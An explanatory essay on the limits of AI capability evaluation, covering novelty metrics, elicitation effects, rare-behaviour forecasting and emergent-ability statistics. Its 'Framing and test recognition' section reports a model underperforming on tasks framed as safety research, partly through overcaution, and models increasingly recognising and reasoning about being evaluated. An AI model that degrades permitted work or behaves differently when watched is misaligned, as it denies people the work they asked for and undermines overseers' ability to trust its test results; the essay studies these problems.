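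A component is any unit the user chooses to count, such as a gene variant, a genotype or a species. Its activity is usually the time it lasts beyond what one would expect without selection. Researchers can estimate this by running a "shadow" copy of the system in which random choices replace selection. If a gene variant lasts 500 steps and similar variants last about 40 in the shadow run, selection accounts for roughly 460 of those steps.

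Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019), in *The MODES Toolbox*, point out that users must choose the components and the noise filter in advance. They also describe how a general measure can give a false alarm. If one component is so useful that selection preserves it forever, its activity keeps growing and raises the population's mean, even though nothing new is happening. Using the median instead helps, but it can fail in the same way if selection is preserving more than half of the components.

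Dolson and colleagues designed MODES to be easier to use and interpret. Its four metrics cover change, novelty, complexity and ecology, where ecology concerns diversity. They tested the metrics on two artificial evolving systems, and the results agreed with what researchers already knew about those systems. This is a sensible check, but it can only test the metrics on behaviour that someone already understands.

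The toolbox has no metric for major transitions, in which several individuals combine into one. Dolson and colleagues count these transitions among the hallmarks of open-ended evolution and say they would welcome a way to measure them. In the scheme of Banzhaf and colleagues, the first such transition would usually be emergence, which is novelty that requires a new concept, so the toolbox lacks a metric for that kind of novelty.

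If these measures were applied to Stringmol with species as the components, they would count the first self-scanning string as a new species. They would also count a string with one unimportant letter changed, if it lasted long enough to pass the noise filter. An old parasite that met replicators able to resist it would still be the same species. Its numbers might fall, but the count would not show that its relation to its partners had changed. One suggestion, from a paper in the 2024 special issue, is to improve activity statistics so that they give insight into the type of evolution taking place, which would mean identifying what is new as well as registering that something is new.

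### An observer who keeps learning

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham. They hold that researchers can quantify open-endedness using an outside observer who learns from what the system produces.

In their definition, a system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or successive versions of a Go-playing program. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t predicts the one at a later time T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

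**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

**Learnability:** for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, a less predictable artifact will always come later. Learnability means that seeing more of the history improves the observer's predictions. For instance, an observer who stops watching in January might have an average loss of 2 for March's artifact and 3 for June's, which fits the novelty condition. If the observer watches until May instead, the loss for June's artifact might fall to 1, which fits the learnability condition. Each condition has to hold at all times, however.

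A television showing random noise illustrates why Hughes and colleagues require both novelty and learnability. Once the observer learns that every pixel value is equally likely, there is nothing new to learn, so the system is not novel. If somebody keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the system is not learnable.

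Hughes and colleagues say that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, meets both conditions for human observers within the game of Go. It kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, and the players could improve by studying them. AdA, an agent trained on tasks in a simulated 3D world, was open-ended only until its novelty began to level off, after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on the task space and the size of the network.

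Stepney and Hickinbotham show that a system will move outside the observer's current model. A good reply to part of the argument is that a learning observer replaces that model as the system changes. By the time the system has moved outside a model from January, the observer may have one from May.

But the loss function does not change. It determines which features of an artifact count, which is how Hughes and colleagues say their definition represents what is interesting. They require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the real artifacts, invent others, and call the system open-ended based on those.

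The choice of loss therefore raises the original problem again. If the loss for an observer of Stringmol depends only on the lengths of strings, it won't change when a mutation gives a replicator a new defence without affecting any lengths. A loss that compares every character would respond to the mutation, but also to a meaningless change of one letter. A higher loss shows that the observer predicted badly, but not what the observer failed to understand. A person who learns to predict the new defence may well understand it, but then they identify it through their new description, not through the loss.

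A measure can keep detecting novelty after the observer's first model has become obsolete, as Hughes and colleagues argue, provided that the loss covers the relevant features. It will not explain that novelty, as Stepney and Hickinbotham point out. For a fixed evaluation suite, this disagreement matters less than what the suite records.

### What identical results rule out

Suppose a suite has 100 items and records only a pass or a fail for each. Write r(A) for the list of results that AI system A gets, and let f be any method of analysing such lists. It could be an average, a factor analysis or a neural network trained to find patterns. If systems A and B get the same results, then

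r(A) = r(B), so f(r(A)) = f(r(B)).

No analysis of those results can tell A and B apart, no matter how sophisticated it is or when someone does it. If the analysis involves chance, its output may vary between runs, but the probability of each output is the same for both systems. An analyst who can tell them apart must have used other information, such as the systems' written reasoning or how long they took.

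The same holds for systems whose results vary from run to run. If every possible list of results is as likely from A as from B, repeating the suite cannot distinguish them, even if they work in entirely different ways.

*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) avoids this difficulty by defining generality relative to a set of tasks. One system is more general than another if it performs above a threshold on more tasks in the set and at least matches the other on the remaining tasks where the other meets the threshold. Two systems that perform identically on the set are then equally general. This comparison is consistent, but it excludes anything the systems can do outside the set.

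Reducing the item results to a total loses much more information. If a system can pass or fail each of 100 items, there are 2^100 possible lists of results, or about 1.27 × 10^30, but only 101 possible totals. About 10^29 different lists give a total of 50. One system might pass only the first 50 items and another only the last 50, and both would get the same score. A reader can tell exactly which items a system passed only if the total is 0 or 100.

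Reducing behaviour to item results can discard information, and so can reducing item results to a total. Later analysis cannot recover what was lost. An evaluator who keeps the item results can still look for patterns that nobody had thought of when the suite came out, and one who keeps full transcripts can look for many more. The Stringmol researchers' log files gave them the same advantage. A suite's items and scoring can therefore stay unchanged while the analysis of its records improves.

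The table applies this to the invented coding suite. It assumes that the evaluator has saved the result of every item.

| New behaviour | Effect on the item results | What it takes to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The system gets better at repairs in general (variation) | More passes across the suite | The existing model may be enough, if nothing else explains the passes |
| It learns to repair concurrency faults (innovation) | More passes on ten items | Someone has to notice what the items share and add a second ability |
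| Copies leave one another notes on a shared disk (emergence) | More passes on later tasks | Someone has to find the notes and introduce the concept of a team |
| It makes the same repairs by a new method | None | Evidence from outside the item results |
| It learns to design large programs, which no item requires | None | A different test |

A frozen measure can detect novelty of any kind, including emergence, but only if the novelty changes something the measure records. Otherwise, it misses even variation. For example, an AI system that becomes twice as fast shows only variation to an observer who already tracks speed, but its pass-or-fail results won't change if it was always within the time limit.

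The kind of novelty matters more for identification, because after an innovation or an emergence somebody has to revise the model or its concepts before the results can show what happened. Even then, the saved results may not contain enough evidence. Ten new passes on concurrency items are a useful clue, but they don't show whether the system read a note.

### Cao and Yang's verifier gap

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) make a related argument about AI that invents new concepts. They distinguish solving a problem using a given set of concepts and a given way of checking answers from changing those concepts or that way of checking. A benchmark supplies the task, the form of an acceptable answer and the standard of success, so they consider it a weak test of the ability to change any of these.

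They describe two obstacles for AI. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing concepts and making them stable enough to reuse. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when its benefits may appear only later. Verification can be hard just because it is slow. A drug may need years of clinical trials, for example, but people already know what success would look like. The deeper problem arises when the standard of success depends on the new concept. For instance, nobody could have tested the value of "entropy" on problems that people had not yet learned to state.

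Cao and Yang express part of the idea in terms of description length. Defining a new concept takes space, but the concept reduces the total length if it shortens the solutions by more than the length of its definition. Suppose a definition takes 20 symbols and cuts each solution from 50 symbols to 45. Across three tasks, the total including the definition rises from 150 symbols to 155. Across ten tasks, it falls from 500 to 470. An evaluator with a fixed set of three tasks would therefore reject a concept that it would keep if it had ten.

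Their formal definition requires a concept to reduce the total length across a family of tasks and to make some previously unsolvable tasks solvable. But they assign infinite length to an unsolvable task, so the total is already infinite before the concept is added. Any concept that makes every task in a finite family solvable therefore passes the length test, however long its own definition is. Comparing lengths only on tasks that were already solvable would fix this flaw.

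The verifier gap concerns the value of a novelty, whereas Stepney and Hickinbotham are concerned with detecting it. A fixed test can detect a novelty well and still measure its value poorly. For example, a proof checker, which is software that verifies that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, can accept a proof that defines a new mathematical object, because the definition can be part of the proof. The result shows that the theorem is proved, but not whether the new object was essential or whether mathematicians will want to use it again.

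Cao and Yang's claims about current AI are harder to accept than their account of evaluation. In July 2026 they wrote that AI systems rarely decide when their vocabulary should grow, and that no system could form the concept of number from scenes of objects without having learned any mathematics. They cite a finding that AI-generated research ideas mostly recombine existing ones, but they report no test of the number example. They acknowledge a limited exception in DreamCoder, a program that turns recurring pieces of its own solutions into reusable functions. If benchmarks are weak tests of concept invention, as they argue, then benchmark results that show no sign of it are weak evidence that AI systems can't do it.

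Later in 2026, AI systems proved several conjectures that mathematicians had left open for decades. This fits Cao and Yang's observation that AI advances fastest where checking is easy and automatic. It fits less well with their view that AI mostly searches within concepts people have supplied, because problems that experts couldn't solve for so long are likely to require new ideas. Proof checkers can confirm that such proofs are correct, but mathematicians have to read them to find out whether they contain a new concept.

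## New capabilities found in an unchanged AI system

Evaluators sometimes discover an ability in an AI system long after they first tested it, even though the system's weights have not changed. Rerunning the same suite will rarely reveal such an ability, since the results can differ only by chance. Evaluators usually have to try a new task, or an old task under new conditions.

Apart from scoring errors, a suite can miss an existing ability because no item requires it or because the test conditions prevent the system from showing it. Fixing the first problem requires new items, while fixing the second requires different conditions, such as better prompts or more time.

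OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a system trained for long-running tasks, they saw failures that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new evaluations based on those failures. The failures were unwanted behaviours rather than skills, but a suite can miss a skill in the same way.

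### Step-by-step prompting in 2022

Evidence about test conditions is easier to collect, because an evaluator can run the same items under different conditions. The best-known case is *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). At the time, researchers often put a few example questions with only their answers before the question being tested. Wei and colleagues added the reasoning steps that led to each answer.

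"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" showed that a language model could solve more math word problems, without retraining, when the examples in its prompt included working as well as answers. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, a model replied that 27 apples were left. After examples with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. With eight worked examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 56.9 percent of the word problems in the GSM8K benchmark, up from 17.9 percent with answer-only examples.

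Wei and colleagues also tested why this worked. They had the network write a row of dots instead of its reasoning, which gave it more computation but no reasoning, and the score barely changed. It also barely changed when they asked for the reasoning after the answer. The gains appeared only in networks of roughly 100 billion parameters and were largest on complicated problems. On single-step problems, the new prompt helped very little or lowered the score, so a suite of such problems would hardly have detected the ability.

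Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then removed the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the network write out its reasoning, and used a second prompt to extract the final answer. The accuracy of a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. Its accuracy fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

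On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same network scored 12.7 percent with one phrase for requesting the final answer and 54.3 percent with another, without any step-by-step reasoning. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so the 12.7 percent is a poor measure of what the network knew.

A higher GSM8K score is only variation on the scale of novelty. Explaining it took an innovation, a new variable in the observer's model for whether the prompt brings out written steps. It didn't take a new concept, since researchers already knew that prompts affect results. The test items were adequate all along, but with the old prompt PaLM would have kept scoring about 18 percent on GSM8K.

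### Scaffolds, attempts and budgets

AI systems now commonly reason in steps without being prompted to, but other test conditions still affect their scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-Bench Pro with a standardized scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Strictly speaking, these are two AI systems built around the same network. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified of 33 percent under low elicitation and 62.2 percent under high elicitation. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and found differences of up to 28 points for a single network.

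Some of these gaps may be partly noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) objects that comparisons of scaffolds rest mostly on single runs, without a rerun of the same setup to measure how much the score varies by chance. This variation can be large. If a system has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the difference between its scores on two identical runs has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

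*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a larger comparison, found smaller effects. It ran three networks with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold barely affected the scores of two networks, but the third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the others. Differences between tasks explained 32 percent of the variance in success, differences between networks 2.7 percent, and differences between scaffolds 0.3 percent. However, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score.

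Extra attempts can reveal differences between systems with similar first-attempt scores. In *AgencyBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 28.1 on its first attempt and Grok-4.1-Fast scored 25.0. After feedback and a second attempt, GPT-5.2 scored 53.1 and Grok-4.1-Fast scored 31.3.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effects of token budget and number of attempts with a single scaffold. They gave six AI systems 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark, and let them submit up to 999 answers. They told the system whether each answer was right in only half of the runs. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. The gains are averages over the six systems, in percentage points.

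| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
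| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain can't be added together because they overlap: repeated answers also use tokens. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it.

Token budgets matter on the two software benchmarks, but raising them above the usual limits produced only small gains because those limits are already generous. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that performance on both benchmarks rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

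AISI recommends treating capability as a curve that shows the score at each token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound. Systems solved about 8 percent of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. Tasks that take people longer also tend to take AI systems more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, one recent system could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, with an 80 percent success rate. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 4 hours at the same success rate.

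More computation doesn't always help. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. An evaluator looking for a hidden ability therefore has to try different settings, not just the highest ones.

This search has no natural end. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that there will always be some further way to improve a result. For dangerous abilities, it suggests matching the effort a motivated bad actor would make, which is a reasonable standard but requires a guess about that actor. It also allows fine-tuning, which changes the weights. An ability that appears only after fine-tuning is weaker evidence about what the original system could do, because the additional training may have contributed to that ability.

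### Average and best-case performance

Average performance is how often a system succeeds on a typical attempt. Best-case performance is what it can achieve at least once, given many attempts or favourable conditions. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05 and k = 50, this is about 92 percent.

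A system's average score on single attempts doesn't determine how many tasks it can solve when given many attempts. Suppose one system has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt, while another always solves the same five tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 5 percent. After 50 attempts at every task, the first system will have solved about 92 of them, and the second will still have solved only five. A suite that allows one attempt per task gives them nearly the same score.

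Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that early warning of new capabilities requires best-case results, because something a system can do only in favourable conditions today may soon be widespread. They propose a small number of long, real-world tasks in which people may help the system past incidental obstacles. They concede that one success shows a task is feasible but is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

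In part of their analysis, McFadyen and colleagues apply a stricter rule, counting a task as within a system's reach only if at least two runs solve it. This guards against flukes but misses weak abilities that a single genuine success would reveal. A system with a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each run would solve it at least twice in five runs only about 2 percent of the time.

Best-case scores can also overstate the ability of a system that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. When McFadyen and colleagues gave credit only for the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where systems found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Users would not get the best-case result without a way to check the answers, though they might with a tool such as a proof checker.

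### Framing and test recognition

The wording of a task can affect a score even when the technical work is the same. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse on programming tasks that looked like safety research. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, describes how OpenAI built matched pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which presented the work as AI safety research in one version and AI capabilities research in the other.

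Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading criteria in the safety versions and about 16 percent in the capabilities versions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on both. The code was the same in both versions, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain Astra's gap, and the safety score understates what Astra could do.

Open refusals explain little of the gap. Without them it was still 5 points, and it was 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed runs in which Astra decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run in which Astra expressed even brief ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the poorer work but doesn't prove that they caused it, since the removed runs may have differed in other ways. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its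 abilities or influence decisions about its release, but could not rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

People noticed the problem before any test detected it. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi recounts that one OpenAI project made no progress with Astra for days, then moved quickly once the researchers switched to another system. A suite that framed all its tasks the same way could not have shown the gap, however many items it had.

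A system may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that OpenAI's o4-mini explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 0.9 percent of samples, and o3 in 2.3 percent. After training intended to reduce scheming, the rates rose to 5.5 percent for o4-mini and 4.5 percent for o3. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test how a system behaves rather than what it can do.

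The problem has grown since then. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo Research thought this made its tests less useful. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of evaluation awareness. These figures count only the awareness a system expresses in writing, so the true rates may be higher. They also don't measure how much recognizing a test changes a capability score. Measuring that would require matched tasks that differ only in how much they look like a test, like the pairs OpenAI used for framing.

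### The arithmetic of a missed ability

Even with ideal test conditions, a suite can miss an ability that none of its items calls for. If the items are a random sample, the risk is easy to calculate. Suppose that an ability shows on 0.5 percent of the tasks people might give a system, and an evaluator draws 300 of those tasks at random. The chance that none of them shows the ability is

0.995^300 ≈ 0.22.

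More than one in five such suites would contain no trace of it. Reducing the risk to 5 percent would take 598 items.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the rate when the ability shows on none of the 300 tasks. Setting (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.01, so the 95 percent upper bound is about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, a sample with no successes would occur less than 5 percent of the time. A rate of 0.5 percent is below this bound, but it would still mean 5,000 occurrences a day in a system that handles a million tasks a day. The bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of tasks sampled, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tasks with no successes.

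Poor elicitation makes a miss more likely. If the ability appears in only one in ten attempts at a suitable task, the rate per draw falls from 0.5 to 0.05 percent, and the chance that 300 draws miss it rises to about 86 percent. The calculation also assumes that someone would recognise the ability behind a recorded pass.

Few benchmarks are random samples of this kind. Designers choose tasks that they have thought of, can obtain and can grade. If an ability never occurred to them or its results are hard to grade automatically, the share of items that test it may be zero, and the benchmark will then miss it no matter how many items it has. For example, failed repairs in SWE-bench Verified, however many there are, can't put a 1 percent upper bound on how often a system can design a large program from scratch.

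Items may also resemble one another. SWE-bench Verified has many Django tasks, and an ability that is useless for Django probably won't help with most of them. In that case, those tasks provide much less evidence than the same number of independently chosen tasks.

An evaluator who suspects a particular ability can learn more from ten tasks written to require it than from 300 random ones. But these hand-picked tasks can't establish a limit on abilities that nobody suspected.

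### Estimating unseen knowledge

A random sample also contains evidence about what it has missed. A naturalist who has caught many butterfly species exactly once probably has others still to find, while one who has caught each species on the list dozens of times has probably found almost all of them. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses these counts to estimate the number of unseen species. Efron and Thisted later used the same idea to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down.

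Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, calling their procedure KnowSum. In one application, they asked a model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared.

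Let n₁ be the number of theorems that appeared once, n₂ the number that appeared twice, and so on. A simple estimate of how many new theorems would appear in t times as many further answers is

t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − t⁴·n₄ + …

With counts of 40, 15, 6 and 2, the estimate for an equal number of further answers (t = 1) is 40 − 15 + 6 − 2 = 29. For ten times as many (t = 10), it is 400 − 1,500 + 6,000 − 20,000 = −15,100, which is impossible because a count can't be negative. KnowSum therefore uses only the first k counts and multiplies each term by a weight. The weight for the s-th term is the probability of at least s successes in k trials, each with a 1/(t + 1) probability of success. With k = 4, the estimate for t = 10 becomes about 77.

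The estimates changed some rankings. ChatGPT-3.5 named more distinct theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). A larger share of ChatGPT-4o's theorems had appeared only rarely, which suggested that more remained unseen.

Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate, but they covered at most three times as much data as the method had seen. The published totals use t = 100, which extrapolates much further than the check supports.

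The totals also may not measure knowledge. KnowSum's estimate was 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a LLaMA model with only 3 billion parameters. The small model probably doesn't know more than six times as many theorems. More likely, Claude repeated familiar names and LLaMA gave more varied answers. Li and colleagues also found that clearer instructions and requests for more names per answer raised the estimates. KnowSum is best understood as an estimate of what the same prompt and settings would eventually produce, so it doesn't remove the problem of elicitation.

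It also counts only kinds of things that someone has already defined. Li and colleagues point out that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it. A longer list of theorems would not show an ability to prove them.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, to address a similar problem. An evaluation may contain a thousand queries, while a popular system receives billions, so behaviour that never appears in the evaluation may still appear in use.

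A single response to a query shows only whether a behaviour occurred that time. Jones and colleagues instead measure the query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. Two queries may both produce harmless responses in a test even though one has p = 0.000001 and the other p = 0.001. An evaluator who measures p can extrapolate from this difference.

They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for the highest scores

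log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where one query in n scores at least ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line to larger n. This means that every tenfold increase in n shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 percent and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 percent. Each tenfold increase then multiplies −log p by 3/4. The forecast is about 0.56 percent for the top query in 10,000 and about 2.1 percent for the top query in 100,000.

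Jones and colleagues tested this on several versions of Claude, using queries for hazardous chemical or biological information. They used samples of 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this task, the method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the data. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

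A behaviour that is unlikely on any one query can also become likely over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.003 percent chance of producing it, the chance that it occurs at least once is about 95 percent.

Measuring such small probabilities can require very many responses to each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates them more efficiently and uses the results in the same type of forecast.

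The forecasts require developers to define the behaviour in advance, and ten data points are few for extrapolating a line over several orders of magnitude. The forecasts also assume that evaluation queries come from the same distribution as users' queries. Developers can approximate this by sampling from past use, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but people change what they ask as they learn what a system can do. For example, once users discover that a system can repair concurrency faults, they will send it more of them, and a sample from the previous month will contain too few.

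## What repeated testing shows after an AI system is updated

Developers often update AI systems by training the network further or changing the code around it, and then run the same suites on the new version. A higher score may come from the update, but luck or altered test conditions can also raise it. An evaluator has to rule those out before asking what the system has gained.

### Comparing two versions item by item

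Suppose the old version of a coding system passes 300 of 500 items and the new version passes 325, a rise from 60 to 65 percent. If the evaluator treats these as two unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.65 × 0.35/500) ≈ 3.1 percentage points.

The 95 percent interval for the gain then runs from about −1 to 11 points, so the update may have done nothing.

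Both versions of the system attempted the same items, and most of those were easy for both or too hard for both. A paired comparison uses the items where their results differ.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 280 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 45 | 155 |

If b is the number of newly passed items, c the number of newly failed items and n the size of the suite, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

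√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 45, c = 20 and n = 500, this is 1.6 points, and the interval shrinks to 1.9–8.1 points. McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. If the update had made no difference, each of the 65 changed items would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 20 would occur about 3 times in 1,000.

The same two scores could also come from 100 newly passed items and 75 newly failed ones. The interval would then run from −0.2 to 10.2 points, which is much weaker evidence of a gain. Percentages alone don't distinguish these cases, so a developer who publishes nothing else leaves readers with the weaker comparison.

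It also helps to run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update. Suppose that after an update, 30 items newly pass and 30 newly fail, leaving the total score unchanged. If only 5 items change between two runs of the old version, the update has clearly changed the system's behavior. If 60 items change between those runs, the result is very little evidence that the update had an effect.

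The calculation assumes that items are independent, but they often aren't. If an update teaches a system one useful fact about Django and 25 items of SWE-bench Verified depend on it, the 25 resulting passes are closer to one piece of evidence than to 25. An evaluator can allow for this by grouping the items by project before estimating the error.

Pairing doesn't help if the test conditions changed along with the system. Developers often release a new network and a new scaffold together, and the evaluator then needs to test all four combinations of old and new network with old and new scaffold.

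| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 60% | 66% |
| New network | 63% | 74% |

The new network adds 3 points with the old scaffold and 8 with the new one. If a report gives only the scores of 60 and 74, users can see how much the whole product improved, but not how much of the gain came from the new network.

### When a jump in score is a jump in capability

A real improvement can still look far bigger or smaller than it is, depending on how hard the items are. If every item in a suite has difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 3 in the item response formula, a system whose ability θ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 will see its score rise from 18 to 82 percent. On a suite whose difficulties are spread evenly from −5 to 5, the same gain in ability raises the score by only about 10 points.

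A large jump in score may only mean that the system has passed a level of difficulty where many of the test items were clustered. To find out whether the capability itself jumped, an evaluator needs another suite with a different spread of difficulty, a finer scoring rule, or results from versions in between. Two versions are never enough to show that a change was sudden, because gradual and sudden changes can produce the same two scores.

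### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

AI researchers have argued about this since 2022, mostly by comparing networks of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller networks lack it and larger ones have it. On simple arithmetic problems, for example, the smaller GPT-3 networks scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the smaller networks' scores would not have predicted that rise.

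Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has 20 steps and the network gets each one right independently with probability p. The expected score is p²⁰ under a rule that accepts only perfect answers, while a rule that counts mistakes gives an expected count of 20(1 − p).

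| Chance of getting each step right | Expected mistakes in 20 steps | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Each row has one fewer mistake than the one before, so the middle column improves evenly. The right-hand column barely changes for three rows, then makes nearly all of its gain. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A network with a 0.3 percent chance of getting each item right would score zero on a 100-item suite about 73 percent of the time, and would seem to lack the ability altogether.

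Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 networks by the number of wrong tokens, and most of the suddenness in their improvement disappeared. Larger test sets showed that the small networks did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other grading multiple-choice answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergent abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

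Wei, Tay and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement. Jason Wei mainly replied that people often care about the harsh scoring rules. For example, a calculator that answers 37 instead of 38 gets no credit for being close. This is a fair point about usefulness, but the underlying skill may still have grown gradually. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a better objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared networks by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a network predicts the next piece of text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring rules.

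In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found another source of jumps. They trained the same small networks repeatedly from different random starting points, and on some tasks each network either learned the skill or didn't. The share that learned it changed gradually with network size. Researchers who train only one network of each size would see a sudden jump, and it would appear at a different size if they repeated the experiment from new starting points.

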